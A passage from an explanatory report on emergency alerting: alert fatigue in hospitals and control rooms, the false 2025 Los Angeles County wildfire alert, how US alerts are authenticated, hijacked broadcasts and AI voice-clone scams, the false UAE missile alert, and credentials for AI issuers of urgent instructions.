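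That kind of explanation defends the decision to warn. The explanations in Carnation could only be admissions of a fault, and the fault kept changing. Each may have been honest and accurate, but a resident who had heard about bad wiring, then water, then a careless contractor had good reason to expect something else to go wrong. After a mechanical failure, people need to know what has changed, and they will believe it only if the next few years pass without another false alarm.

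## Limits on the number, repetition and reach of alerts

People in Carnation probably stopped evacuating when the siren sounded because of its repeated false alarms. Correct alerts can also lose their effect when there are too many of them. Alert fatigue is a fall in attention or compliance caused by the number of alerts, whether true or false. Better detection would help against the cry-wolf effect, but it does little for someone who already gets forty correct alerts an hour.

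### What volume does to hospital staff

Hospitals have some of the best records of alert fatigue because their software logs each alert and often the response to it. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* reports 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in one intensive care unit in 31 days, or a new alarm every four or five seconds. The unit had about 20 patients at a time. Staff acted on 5 percent of the alarms. A nurse who attended to every alarm would have no time for other work, so staff have to ignore most of them and risk ignoring some that matter.

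Doctors do much the same with warnings on their screens. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations that may be dangerous. Clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of these alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent.

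*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a doctor may dismiss an alert because it is a duplicate or because she has already allowed for the risk, so an override isn't proof of fatigue. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent of overrides inappropriate. That range is too wide to show how much harm overriding does, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

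To tell fatigue from sensible dismissal, researchers have to check whether people respond less when they get more alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) did this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians also typically received almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, of which they accepted practically none.

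Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the result. But sicker patients set off more reminders, and although the researchers adjusted for this statistically, some of the effect may still come from harder cases.

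The researchers also checked whether people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen for months. They found no such decline for six newly introduced reminders. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. The evidence is therefore better for reducing the number and repetition of alerts than for redesigning old alerts to look new.

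More alarms don't slow every response equally. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 396,011 monitor alarms recorded in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132. An increase of 128 alarms an hour slowed the high-severity response by one second, while an increase of only about five slowed the low-severity response by as much. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to alarms they consider serious, at least when the system marks them clearly. However, these times show how quickly staff confirmed alarms, not how quickly they treated patients.

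### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

One large academic hospital found that its new system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, alerts fell by 75 percent and staff accepted more of the rest.

Results for bedside monitors are more mixed. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies from intensive care. In one, nurses adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15 percent, and alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43 percent. In another, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. The studies rarely measured whether patients did better, so hospitals can't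 yet be sure that reducing alarms is safe.

Ranking alerts is an alternative to removing them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The system stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions it flagged at the "mandatory" level, 54.2 percent at the "warning" level and 0.99 percent at the "reminder" level. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3 percent of the total, which may be why doctors still took them seriously. However, the name suggests that doctors couldn't easily click past these alerts. If so, the 96.9 percent is partly a result of the software blocking them. The reminder figure is easier to interpret. More than 50,000 reminders changed about 500 prescriptions, and the rest only added to the number of alerts doctors received.

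### Alarm targets in industrial control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants went further than hospitals and set numerical targets for alarms. The two main documents that set these targets are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a US standard. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, brings together the targets from both.

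| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About one every ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | No more than 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% |
| Split between priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The first target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Each bed in the intensive care unit produced about 41 monitor alarms an hour, nearly seven times the target average for a whole control-room console. The targets were never meant for hospitals, and a nurse can silence many alarms after a glance, but the gap is still large.

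The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 did more than any other accident to show why such targets matter. An electrical storm had upset the plant that morning. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid overfilled a drum on the line to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The line broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins, and missed the one warning that the drum's level was high.

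*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes, along with the misleading valve reading, screens that gave no overview of the process and the attempt to keep the plant running. Fewer alarms would have made the problem with the drum easier to notice, but wouldn't have revealed that the valve was shut.

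Many of the 275 alarms were presumably accurate, since much of the plant was outside its normal limits, so a false alarm ratio would not have revealed the problem. A simple cap would not have helped either, because a system that stopped issuing alarms after the tenth might have left out the one about the drum.

The industry's remedy is to cut most excess alarms beforehand through alarm rationalisation, in which engineers and operators review the possible alarms and decide which to keep and how urgent each one is. A good test, from HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, is that every alarm should have a defined response. If a condition requires no action from the operator, it should appear on a display without setting off an alarm. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time and then brings it back so that it isn't forgotten.

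Operators who face too many alarms on ordinary days learn habits that they carry into a crisis. HPOG, a British group that publishes guidance on human error in the oil and gas industry, reports that operators routinely ignored alarms at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day. The recommended rate of one every ten minutes is 144 a day, so if a single console received all the alarms, operators were ignoring alarms that came at only two to three times that rate.

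### When the public switches alerts off

Unlike control-room operators, most phone owners can opt out of the alerts they receive. People in the United States can turn off every category of emergency alert on their phones except national ones. Canada doesn't let people opt out of its most serious alerts, which keeps them reachable but means they can't block those alerts if an issuer sends too many.

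The evidence that people turn alerts off is mostly anecdotal. Before 5 a.m. on 4 October 2024, Texas sent an alert to phones across the state about a man wanted for shooting a police officer in Hall County, in the Panhandle, hundreds of miles from most of the people who received it. Thousands complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and many Texans said online that they had turned their alerts off. It is unclear from the complaints how many people did so, or whether they later turned the alerts back on. Someone who turned them off in anger and then forgot may still rely on them for warnings.

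### Burglar alarms and the police

Burglar alarms call for an immediate police response, and in US cities well over nine in ten of these calls are false. Cities first tried fining the owners, who are typically allowed a few free false alarms a year and then pay a fine that rises with each further one. Montgomery County, Maryland, which combined fines with registration, reported that alarm calls fell by more than half in about a decade, although the number of alarm systems grew.

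Other cities stopped sending officers to alarms that nobody had checked. Under this policy, called verified response, someone such as a private guard at the building or a monitoring company watching live video must first find signs of a break-in. Salt Lake City adopted it in December 2000, and police dispatches to burglar alarms fell by about 90 percent. Cities usually exempt panic buttons, because a person has to press them.

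Alarm companies object that when nobody can verify an alarm, a real burglar gets more time or gets away, and that must sometimes happen. Before Seattle introduced a similar rule in October 2024, its police said they had received about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 and confirmed a crime in fewer than 4 percent. That could still be as many as 500 crimes a year, though some would have had a witness or camera to verify the alarm, and many burglars leave before the police arrive anyway. The 90 percent drop in dispatches in Salt Lake City doesn't show whether the companies are right, because refusing to send officers reduces dispatches however many burglars there are. Figures on burglaries and arrests would be a fairer test.

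Verification suits burglar alarms much better than wildfire alerts, because a delay of several minutes in an empty shop mostly puts property at risk. Fines don't transfer well to emergency alerts either. A shopkeeper who has to pay for false alarms gets the sensor repaired, but an emergency manager who expects punishment may send fewer alerts. ProPublica reports that some officials already hold back for fear of wearying the public, and that others have lost their jobs after warning of a disaster that did not develop as feared. In July 2025, as floodwater came down the Guadalupe River in Texas towards homes and summer camps, officials in Kerr County sent no alerts of their own through the federal system.

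### Ten million phones in Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires began, the Kenneth Fire started near West Hills, at the western end of the San Fernando Valley. Los Angeles County's emergency staff used software from the company Genasys to prepare a phone alert for people near the fire. The software lets staff pick zones from a map and sends the alert to the federal system, IPAWS, which passes it to the phone companies.

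The staff chose the right zones, but the outline of the area never reached the federal channel for phone alerts, and at 3:56 p.m. the message went to the whole county, nearly 10 million people, and to some phones outside it. The text said that officials had issued an evacuation warning "in your area", according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025). People in Long Beach or on Catalina Island would reasonably have thought the warning applied to them. LAist's *LA County has some answers* adds that people who tried the link for details often couldn't open it.

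The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes after the original, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). That was quick for such a mistake. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, and Ontario took 108 minutes to correct a false nuclear alert in 2020, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro. But cancelling the alert could only stop it from reaching phones that hadn't yet received it.

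At 4:24 the next morning, another false alert woke people across the county, and officials took nearly three hours to acknowledge the error. Old messages kept reappearing for days. Kofsky (2025), in *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, quotes one coordinator texting a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise." The county told the FCC that it had no active alerts, "in an effort to control this error". It seems to have cleared its genuine alerts during a wildfire emergency to try to stop the false ones, which continued anyway.

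Los Angeles County (2025), in a letter to Garcia, relayed an explanation that phone equipment had stored old messages and sent them when its power returned. Garcia's office later blamed overloaded networks, alerts that stayed active too long and messages without unique identifiers, and said downed cell towers were not the cause. The two accounts overlap, because a message can reappear only if the network still has it and the phone can't identify it as a repeat.

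Genasys denied that its software had failed. It said that a local network disruption had kept the outline out of one channel, that the operator had set up the alert correctly, and that all the other channels had reached the right area. It also complained that nobody had reported its successes. According to Genasys, alerts in earlier fires went out an average of 40 to 60 minutes after first responders requested them, and its platform cut this to six minutes. The company says this "likely saved hundreds of lives", but gives no calculation.

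The six-minute figure, if accurate, is impressive, but it covers only the time after someone requests an alert. An independent review for the county found that the process for communicating evacuation decisions was slow and convoluted, and that only four staff members had training on the new software when the fires started, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Faster software couldn't help people in west Altadena until someone requested an evacuation alert for them. The 130-page review doesn't mention the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One official explained that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

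### Missing data should stop an alert

Genasys may well be right that the network lost the outline, but networks fail in disasters. The software let the alert go ahead without an outline and didn't warn the staff that it was missing. In effect, the system treated a missing outline as covering the whole county, when it could have blocked the alert.

Blocking the alert would have left people near the fire with nothing on that channel until someone noticed. This is a good reason to hold the alert and immediately tell the operator why. The operator was at a desk and could have sent it again, probably within a minute or so. Issuers sometimes want a county-wide alert, for a tsunami for instance, but they should have to choose "whole county" explicitly.

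The county says the software now warns users before they send a county-wide alert, but this helps only if the check happens late enough. On 9 January the alert looked correct on the operator's screen, and the county noticed nothing wrong until the message was public. A safer check would compare the area the operator chose with the area the federal system received. Genasys says it has since added safeguards of this kind, and that they were working within 48 hours.

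### Which limits survive a fast disaster

A limit that stops a false alert on a quiet day may also stop true ones in an emergency. In the Camp Fire of 2018, a limit would have had to let alerts go out quickly and widely. A utility worker reported flames about seven miles from Paradise, California, at around 6:20 a.m., according to Harvard's Ash Center (2026), and the fire reached the town within two hours. Many residents never received an official alert, and 85 people died. In the Los Angeles fires, a limit would have had to allow frequent updates, since emergency teams changed the status of zones more than 400 times by Genasys's count.

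| Limit | The false alert of 9 January | A fast fire with many true alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on alerts per issuer per hour | No effect, since one message did the damage | Blocks true alerts once the quota runs out |
| Second approval above a set reach | Could stop it, if the check uses the final area | Little delay for single zones, more for a whole town |
| Short expiry times | Fewer old alerts reappear | An alert may lapse while the danger lasts |
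| Duplicate suppression | Fewer repeats | Safe unless it hides an update |
| Reserved top tier | A quieter message, since it only told people to get ready | Works if issuers haven't overused the tier |

An hourly cap works worst. If each of the 400 changes had needed its own alert, a cap of five an hour would have spread them over 80 hours. Software faults can also increase the number of alerts needed. Kofsky reports that on 7 January county staff selected several zones at once, found that the software alerted only one of them, and had to send a separate alert for each zone. A cap would have counted each of these alerts towards the limit, even though staff were only working around the bug. It would also count ten alerts to ten different zones as ten, although each household would receive only one.

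A cap is still useful where software can send alerts without a person, because a faulty program could send thousands of messages in an hour, far more than a county official could write. An unusual rate should therefore prompt a person to check the system while alerts keep going out, and only an extreme rate should stop it. Counting alerts per phone would also come closer to measuring fatigue than counting them per issuer.

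Limiting reach works better, because the harm from a false alert grows with the number of people who get it, while most true fire alerts cover a few zones. A rule could require a second person's approval for any alert to more than 200,000 people. It would have applied to the 9 January alert, provided the system counted recipients after the outline disappeared, but not to an evacuation of Paradise, a town of about 26,000. Earthquake alerts can't wait for approval, so people would have to approve their reach in advance. The threshold also needs to apply to the combined reach of related alerts, or a program could alert a whole county one zone at a time without triggering the check.

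An expiry time stops an old alert only if the phone or the cell tower enforces it. In Los Angeles, the county's system showed no active alerts while phones kept buzzing. A short expiry is also risky in a long fire, because people may think the danger has passed when their alert lapses. Issuers could renew an alert every hour or so for people entering the area, without sounding it again on phones that have already shown it, and send a separate all-clear at the end. The county now includes the date and time in its messages, which at least lets people recognise an old one.

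Suppressing duplicates adds almost no delay, and repeats appear to do particular harm, based on the clinic data. The phone should match messages by a unique identifier, because if it matched them by wording, it might discard an order to leave that resembled the earlier warning to get ready. Some repetition is useful at night, when people may sleep through the first alert, so the phone could keep sounding until its owner dismisses the message and then stay quiet.

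Of these limits, a top tier reserved for the most urgent alerts has the best support in evidence from hospitals and control rooms. For the public, phones could sound a loud alarm only for instructions to act immediately and use an ordinary tone for messages to get ready. Keeping the tier small is difficult because every issuer thinks its own emergency is serious, and an official who under-ranks a fatal fire will face more blame than one who over-ranks ten harmless ones. A fixed quota, such as the control rooms' 5 percent, makes sense over a year but not during a disaster like the fire in Paradise, California, when nearly every alert would have belonged in the top tier. Issuers could instead define the tier by the action people need to take and review afterwards how often each issuer used it.

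## Proving that an urgent instruction is genuine

Authentication proves that a message comes from the issuer it names and that nobody has altered it. It is meant to prevent forged alerts, which limits on the number and reach of alerts do not address. But someone who receives an urgent instruction may also want to know whether the issuer was entitled to send it and whether what it says is true.

| Message | Did the named issuer send it? | Was the sender entitled to? | Was it true? |
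|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's missile alert, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Los Angeles County's alert of 9 January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only near the fire |
| Emergency tones on a hijacked radio station | No | No | No |
| A neighbour shouting that everyone must leave because a fire is coming, when one is | Yes | No | Yes |

Stronger authentication could have stopped only the hijacked broadcast, because Hawaii and Los Angeles County sent their false alerts themselves through the proper channels. Authentication could also do harm if people learned to ignore warnings from anyone without official credentials, since a neighbour with no authority to order an evacuation can still be right about a fire.

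### How a US public alert is signed

Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities in the United States send public alerts through IPAWS, a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance* (2024), a draft manual for software developers, describes the process.

1. A vetted emergency management organisation sponsors the issuer. The issuer gets a digital certificate, a file that ties a cryptographic key to its name. FEMA also records which kinds of event and which areas the issuer may send alerts about on each channel, such as phones or broadcast stations.
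2. The issuer writes the alert in software it has bought. The software puts it into the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard format that lets one message go out over many channels.
3. The software signs the message with the issuer's key. The signature depends on the exact content, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the message. It also makes it hard for the issuer to deny having sent it.
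4. The gateway checks the signature, the certificate and the issuer's permissions. If the issuer lacks permission for a channel, the gateway rejects the message on that channel but can still send it on others.
5. For phones, the gateway converts the alert into a shorter format and passes it to the phone companies, which broadcast it from their towers.

A computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second, so this safeguard uses almost no lead time. The main risk is that it will block a true alert. TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Issues Update to FEMA Digital Certificates* reports that a manufacturer urged broadcasters to update their alert equipment because a certificate the equipment relied on was due to expire on 21 August. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires stations to reject CAP alerts with invalid signatures, so a station that missed the update might have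 rejected a genuine tornado warning.

The gateway's permissions limit the damage an issuer can do outside its own area, but not inside it. Los Angeles County is authorized to alert the whole county, so a check on its permissions would not have stopped its false alert. A signature also does not help if the software loses part of a message before signing it, because the signature then authenticates the faulty message. FEMA does not certify the software that issuers buy.

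According to slides on the website of the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, signatures are optional in CAP, and issuers generally didn't use them when the slides were written. Another question in the slides is who would manage the certificates and be responsible for the root certificate, on which all the others depend. The United States has given that job to FEMA, but nobody has an equivalent role for urgent instructions from private apps, robots or AI assistants.

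### Forged and hijacked alerts

The issuer's signature doesn't protect the last link, from the tower to the phone. Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026), in *From Spoofing to Trust*, explain that mobile network standards require emergency alerts to reach phones without prior authentication or a valid subscription. This lets a tourist or someone with an unpaid bill receive a tsunami warning, but it also means that phones display alerts without verifying who sent them. In a controlled laboratory, all five devices the researchers tested, from several manufacturers, displayed forged alerts. Europe and South Korea share this weakness with the United States because they use the same type of broadcast message.

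A forger of this kind could reach only phones in a limited area, so they could not repeat what happened in Hawaii. But a false order to leave one crowded building could still cause injuries, and a forged alert can contain a link to a fraudulent website.

Abou Hasna and colleagues propose that a phone compare each alert with what neighbouring cells are broadcasting and flag any alert that comes from only one source. Issuers would not have to change anything. However, after an earthquake or a fire, only one tower may still be working in some places, so phones should flag single-source alerts rather than block them. Phones could also show the alert immediately and add the flag after checking, because waiting even a few seconds would use up much of the warning time for an earthquake.

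Older broadcast equipment has been easier to hijack than the gateway. In November 2025, the FCC warned of a "recent string of cyber intrusions" in which hackers took over radio equipment and broadcast fake emergency messages and obscenities (Satter and Vicens, 2025, *FCC says hackers hijack US radio gear to send fake alerts, obscenities*). The broadcasts included the Attention Signal, the harsh tone that precedes official warnings. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* reports that the attacks hit several stations in Texas and Virginia, and that some found out only when listeners complained. A signature doesn't stop these attacks because the hackers' messages never pass through the gateway.

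In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) recalls a hijacked alert that told television viewers in several states more than a decade ago that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves". Hardly anyone would have obeyed that message, but a false warning of a chemical leak would be more believable.

In June 2026, the FCC adopted rules that require broadcasters to use stronger passwords, install security patches promptly and protect their alert equipment with firewalls or something comparable, according to Radio Online's *FCC Adopts EAS Cybersecurity, Modernization Rules*. Broadcasters must also change default passwords before they operate the equipment, according to Lerman Senter's *New EAS Security Rules Take Effect Soon*. The rules took effect on 29 September. These basic precautions probably would have prevented some of the hijackings if stations had taken them earlier.

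### Forged emergencies aimed at one person

A forger who wants money has little reason to attack a public warning system if they can get it with a phone call. The caller may pose as a relative, official or executive, and software can now imitate that person's voice.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). About 71 percent of that money went to investment scams, which depend more on the promise of profit than on an emergency. The losses from forged urgency were much smaller:

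- Victims reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble.
- Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-related email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or another trusted contact to redirect a payment. The figure includes requests by cloned voice. There were only 135 complaints, so the average loss was about $224,000.
- People lost about $7 million to AI-related impersonation of government officials.

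The figures for AI are probably too low, because victims often can't tell whether a caller used it. The FBI says the same about investment scams. Some people may make the opposite mistake and take a convincing human impostor for AI. Losses to all government impersonation were far higher, at $798 million, and had almost doubled in a year. AI may have contributed to that rise, but complaints that mentioned it accounted for less than 1 percent of the losses.

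People are bad at recognising synthetic voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 clips of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Human speakers recorded half of the clips, and software generated the other half from the same scripts. Listeners identified 37.5 percent correctly, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with moderate or high confidence. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained.

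With so few listeners and clips, the exact percentage means little. The human clips came from only two people reading a script, which may have made them sound artificial. The AI voices were also generic, while a mother hearing a clone of her daughter's voice can compare it with her memory of the real one. That memory might also make her more willing to believe the clone, especially over a poor phone line.

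People who fail to recognise an AI voice don't necessarily obey it. However, Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which a system that made calls by itself extracted sensitive information "at substantial rates". They also cite Tu and colleagues, who found that people often comply with scam calls even while expressing suspicion. If so, teaching people to be more suspicious won't be enough unless they also learn how to act on their suspicion.

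### Why urgency works against checking

The cost–loss rule helps explain why a suspicious person might still pay. Suppose a mother gets a call in her daughter's voice asking for $5,000 within the hour, and she would give $500,000 to keep her daughter safe. Paying makes sense if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the call is real. A forger can therefore succeed even if the mother thinks the call is probably fake, as long as she isn't sure.

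That calculation covers only paying and refusing, but she could also ring her daughter first, which would take two minutes and probably reveal the truth. The forger therefore has to make the delay seem dangerous or keep her on the line so that she can't make the call. Either tactic prevents milling, which would normally protect her.

Some scam callers imitate official procedures. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of software that detects scams, derived a five-stage script from real cases. The caller poses as a prosecutor, accuses the target of involvement in a crime and claims to be recording interviews with suspected victims. The caller doesn't ask for bank details until the fourth stage. By then the target has spent several minutes answering questions from someone who seems to be an official, and hanging up may feel like obstructing an investigation.

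Real emergency alerts and scams both claim to come from an authority and leave little time to check. People who learn to obey alerts promptly might become easier to deceive, although nobody seems to have tested this. The requested action is a better guide to whether a message is genuine than its tone. Authorities use public alerts to tell people to take shelter or leave, while most fraudulent callers ask for money, passwords or secrecy.

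### Which defences work in time

An individual's best defence is probably to hang up and call back on a number they already have. This works however good the imitation is, because the forger controls only the call they made. A criminal can sometimes take over the real person's phone number, a fraud called SIM swapping, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about it in 2025. It must be more common for the relative not to answer, which a frightened parent could take as proof of a kidnapping. It helps to have someone else to ring, such as a flatmate or the school.

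Organisations can do the same with payment instructions. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze that account a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri sent it over $1.3 million. The receiving bank therefore asked the sending bank to confirm the city's instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money. This check worked only because another victim had already reported the account, whereas a call to the payee before the transfer would not have needed an earlier report.

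A family can also agree on a password that a caller must give before anyone sends money. Checking it takes seconds and doesn't require a second phone line. But a relative who really is in trouble may have forgotten it, and a family that has never practised may not think to ask. If the caller can't give the password, the family should call back rather than assume fraud. Passwords are less practical for officials, who can't share one with every citizen.

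Caller authentication, in which phone companies sign calls to vouch for the number on the screen, requires no effort from the person who answers. It makes a police station's number harder to fake. However, it verifies only the number, so a criminal who calls from their own number can pass the check.

Delaying payments protects people who don't check whether an instruction is genuine. The FBI tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 percent. Victims probably reported these cases quickly, so the average victim should expect to recover less. But the figure shows that money can often still be frozen for a while after a transfer. If a bank held a customer's first large payment to a new account for a few hours, many victims would have time to calm down and speak to someone. Some home buyers would miss a deadline, but that seems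 acceptable if banks let customers arrange exceptions in advance.

Bank delays offer less protection against fraud that uses other kinds of payment. Complaints that mentioned both AI and cryptocurrency account for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. A bank can delay the transfer a victim makes to buy cryptocurrency, but it cannot delay the victim's later transfers of that cryptocurrency.

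Labels on synthetic media are the weakest of these defences. Developers can build a hidden marker into generated speech so that software can identify it, but criminals will choose tools that don't add one. People may then wrongly assume that unlabelled speech is human and therefore honest. A label also doesn't show whether a message is genuine, because BEACON reads real government alerts in a synthetic voice and many scammers speak in their own voices.

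### The false missile alerts in the United Arab Emirates

The public warning system in the United Arab Emirates looks simpler to residents than the American one. Missile alerts to phones come from a single national issuer, the Ministry of Interior, so they don't have to work out which of several authorities is entitled to warn them. But a fault in a central system can affect much of the country.

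Iran had attacked the UAE after the US-Israeli war on Iran began in late February 2026. On Friday 26 June, about a week after the United States and Iran reached an interim ceasefire, phones in Dubai received a missile alert, according to AP's *Missile alert goes off in Dubai in the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The National's *Friday afternoon safety alerts due to 'technical malfunction', authorities say* (2026) reports that people in Abu Dhabi also received it. The alert told people to seek shelter and avoid open areas. According to Mishra's *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert* (2026), an all-clear followed minutes later, and then another message asked people to disregard the warning.

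The Peninsula's *UAE says technical malfunction in early warning system resolved* (2026) reports that the national emergency authority, NCEMA, apologised and said a technical malfunction in the early warning system had sent the messages by accident. Because the messages were not forged, a digital signature check on every phone that evening would have confirmed that the alert came from the Ministry of Interior, giving residents one more reason to believe a false warning.

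The wording would not have helped them much either. A missile alert on 4 May had told people to "immediately seek a safe place in the closest secure building", according to AFP's *UAE briefly issues alert for 'potential missile threats'* (2026). The ministry used the same words on 18 August, when Iran fired two ballistic missiles towards the country, as quoted in Witherspoon's *UAE says Iran targeted its territory with two missiles* (2026). Standard wording makes alerts easier to understand, but it also means a malfunction can produce a message that looks just like a real one. Taking shelter was the right decision in June, given the recent attacks and how little effort it takes to go indoors.

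The correction could have been clearer. An all-clear implies that a threat existed and has passed, while "disregard the previous warning" implies that there never was one. People who got both within minutes may not have known which to believe. It would have been better to admit the error in one message.

Lacsina reports in *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction* that NCEMA also urged people to rely on official channels and not to circulate unofficial information. This is sensible advice in a war, when rumours spread quickly, but it doesn't help when the official channel is wrong. People then need a source with its own evidence, such as the Ministry of Defence, which separately announced in August that it had detected missiles. If people sheltering in June had looked for such a statement and found none, they would have had a reason to doubt the alert, though a weak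 one in the first few minutes.

The alerts that summer may also have looked less reliable than they were. Witherspoon reports that the attack behind a July alert never entered UAE territory, and that neither of the August missiles hit land. Residents who judged alerts by whether anything landed nearby could have counted three false alarms in a row, although only the June alert was false.

### What an AI issuer should carry

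An AI system that sends urgent instructions could use the same kind of credentials as a US emergency agency, but it should have its own certificate rather than share its operator's. If a county's AI system signs with the county's key, the gateway can't distinguish its messages from those of the county's staff, and the county can't revoke the system's access without also revoking its staff's.

| What the message carries | What it establishes | Who can use it within seconds |
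|---|---|---|
| Identity of the system | Which program sent it | The gateway or the phone |
| Answerable body | Who has to correct a mistake and explain it | A person, if they recognise the name |
| Scope of authority | Which dangers, places and actions the system may give instructions about | The gateway or the phone |
| Expiry time | Whether the instruction is still current | The phone |
| Second channel for checking | Whether other evidence supports it | A person, but only if they can check while complying |

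FEMA's permissions cover types of events and geographic areas, but an AI issuer's permissions should also cover the actions it can tell people to take. For example, a city might let a system tell people to stay indoors during a chemical leak, but not let it tell a hospital to evacuate. The gateway could enforce this only if the message included the action in a standard code as well as in ordinary language. Otherwise, a system could get approval for "stay indoors" and write "leave now" in the text.

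Naming the organization accountable for an instruction matters more after the event, when people want a correction and perhaps compensation, than during it. Penalties for false alerts may also make that organization more careful. But a name is easy to copy; for example, anyone could have printed the "Emergency Guide Robot" label on the robot at Georgia Tech.

Both the message and the certificate should have expiry times. A short-lived certificate limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it has to renew reliably, or the system will be unable to send authenticated instructions in an emergency. The second channel must use different evidence from the first, because a web page that displays the AI system's own output will repeat any errors in that output.

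A frightened person can use very little of this within seconds. Even Bean and colleagues' volunteers, who were in no danger, believed a detailed alert about as readily whether or not it named an issuer. Phones and gateways should therefore check the identity, scope and expiry automatically, and reserve the emergency tone for messages that pass. People would then only have to recognise the tone, which they could learn in a drill. This works only if ordinary apps cannot play the tone.

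The designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails, because a genuine flood warning can carry an expired certificate. If the message asks for something easy and safe, such as getting under a table, the phone could still show it and mark it as unverified. If it asks people to leave home or unlock a door, the phone should hold it back until another source confirms it. Some genuine alerts would arrive late, so the issuer needs to learn of the failure immediately and have another way to reach people.

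People can also learn a few rules in advance about what a genuine issuer will never ask for. Customers who know that their bank never tells anyone to move money to a "safe" account can reject a call asking them to do so without working out who is calling. An AI issuer could likewise promise never to ask for payment, passwords or secrecy. Even someone too frightened to check a caller's identity may remember such a rule.

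## Systems that already give orders without human approval

Earthquake early warning and aircraft collision avoidance systems both issue urgent instructions that no person has approved. Japan has sent automatic earthquake warnings to the public since 2007, and large airliners almost everywhere must carry collision avoidance equipment. Both kinds of system have been in use long enough to show why people follow their instructions and how the arrangement can fail.

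### Why nobody can approve an earthquake alert

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The P-wave travels faster and usually does less damage, while the slower S-wave brings most of the destructive shaking. Sensors near the source pick up the P-wave, and software uses the first few seconds of data to estimate where the earthquake began, how large it is and how hard the ground will shake in each place. The alert then travels over phone and internet networks, much faster than either wave.

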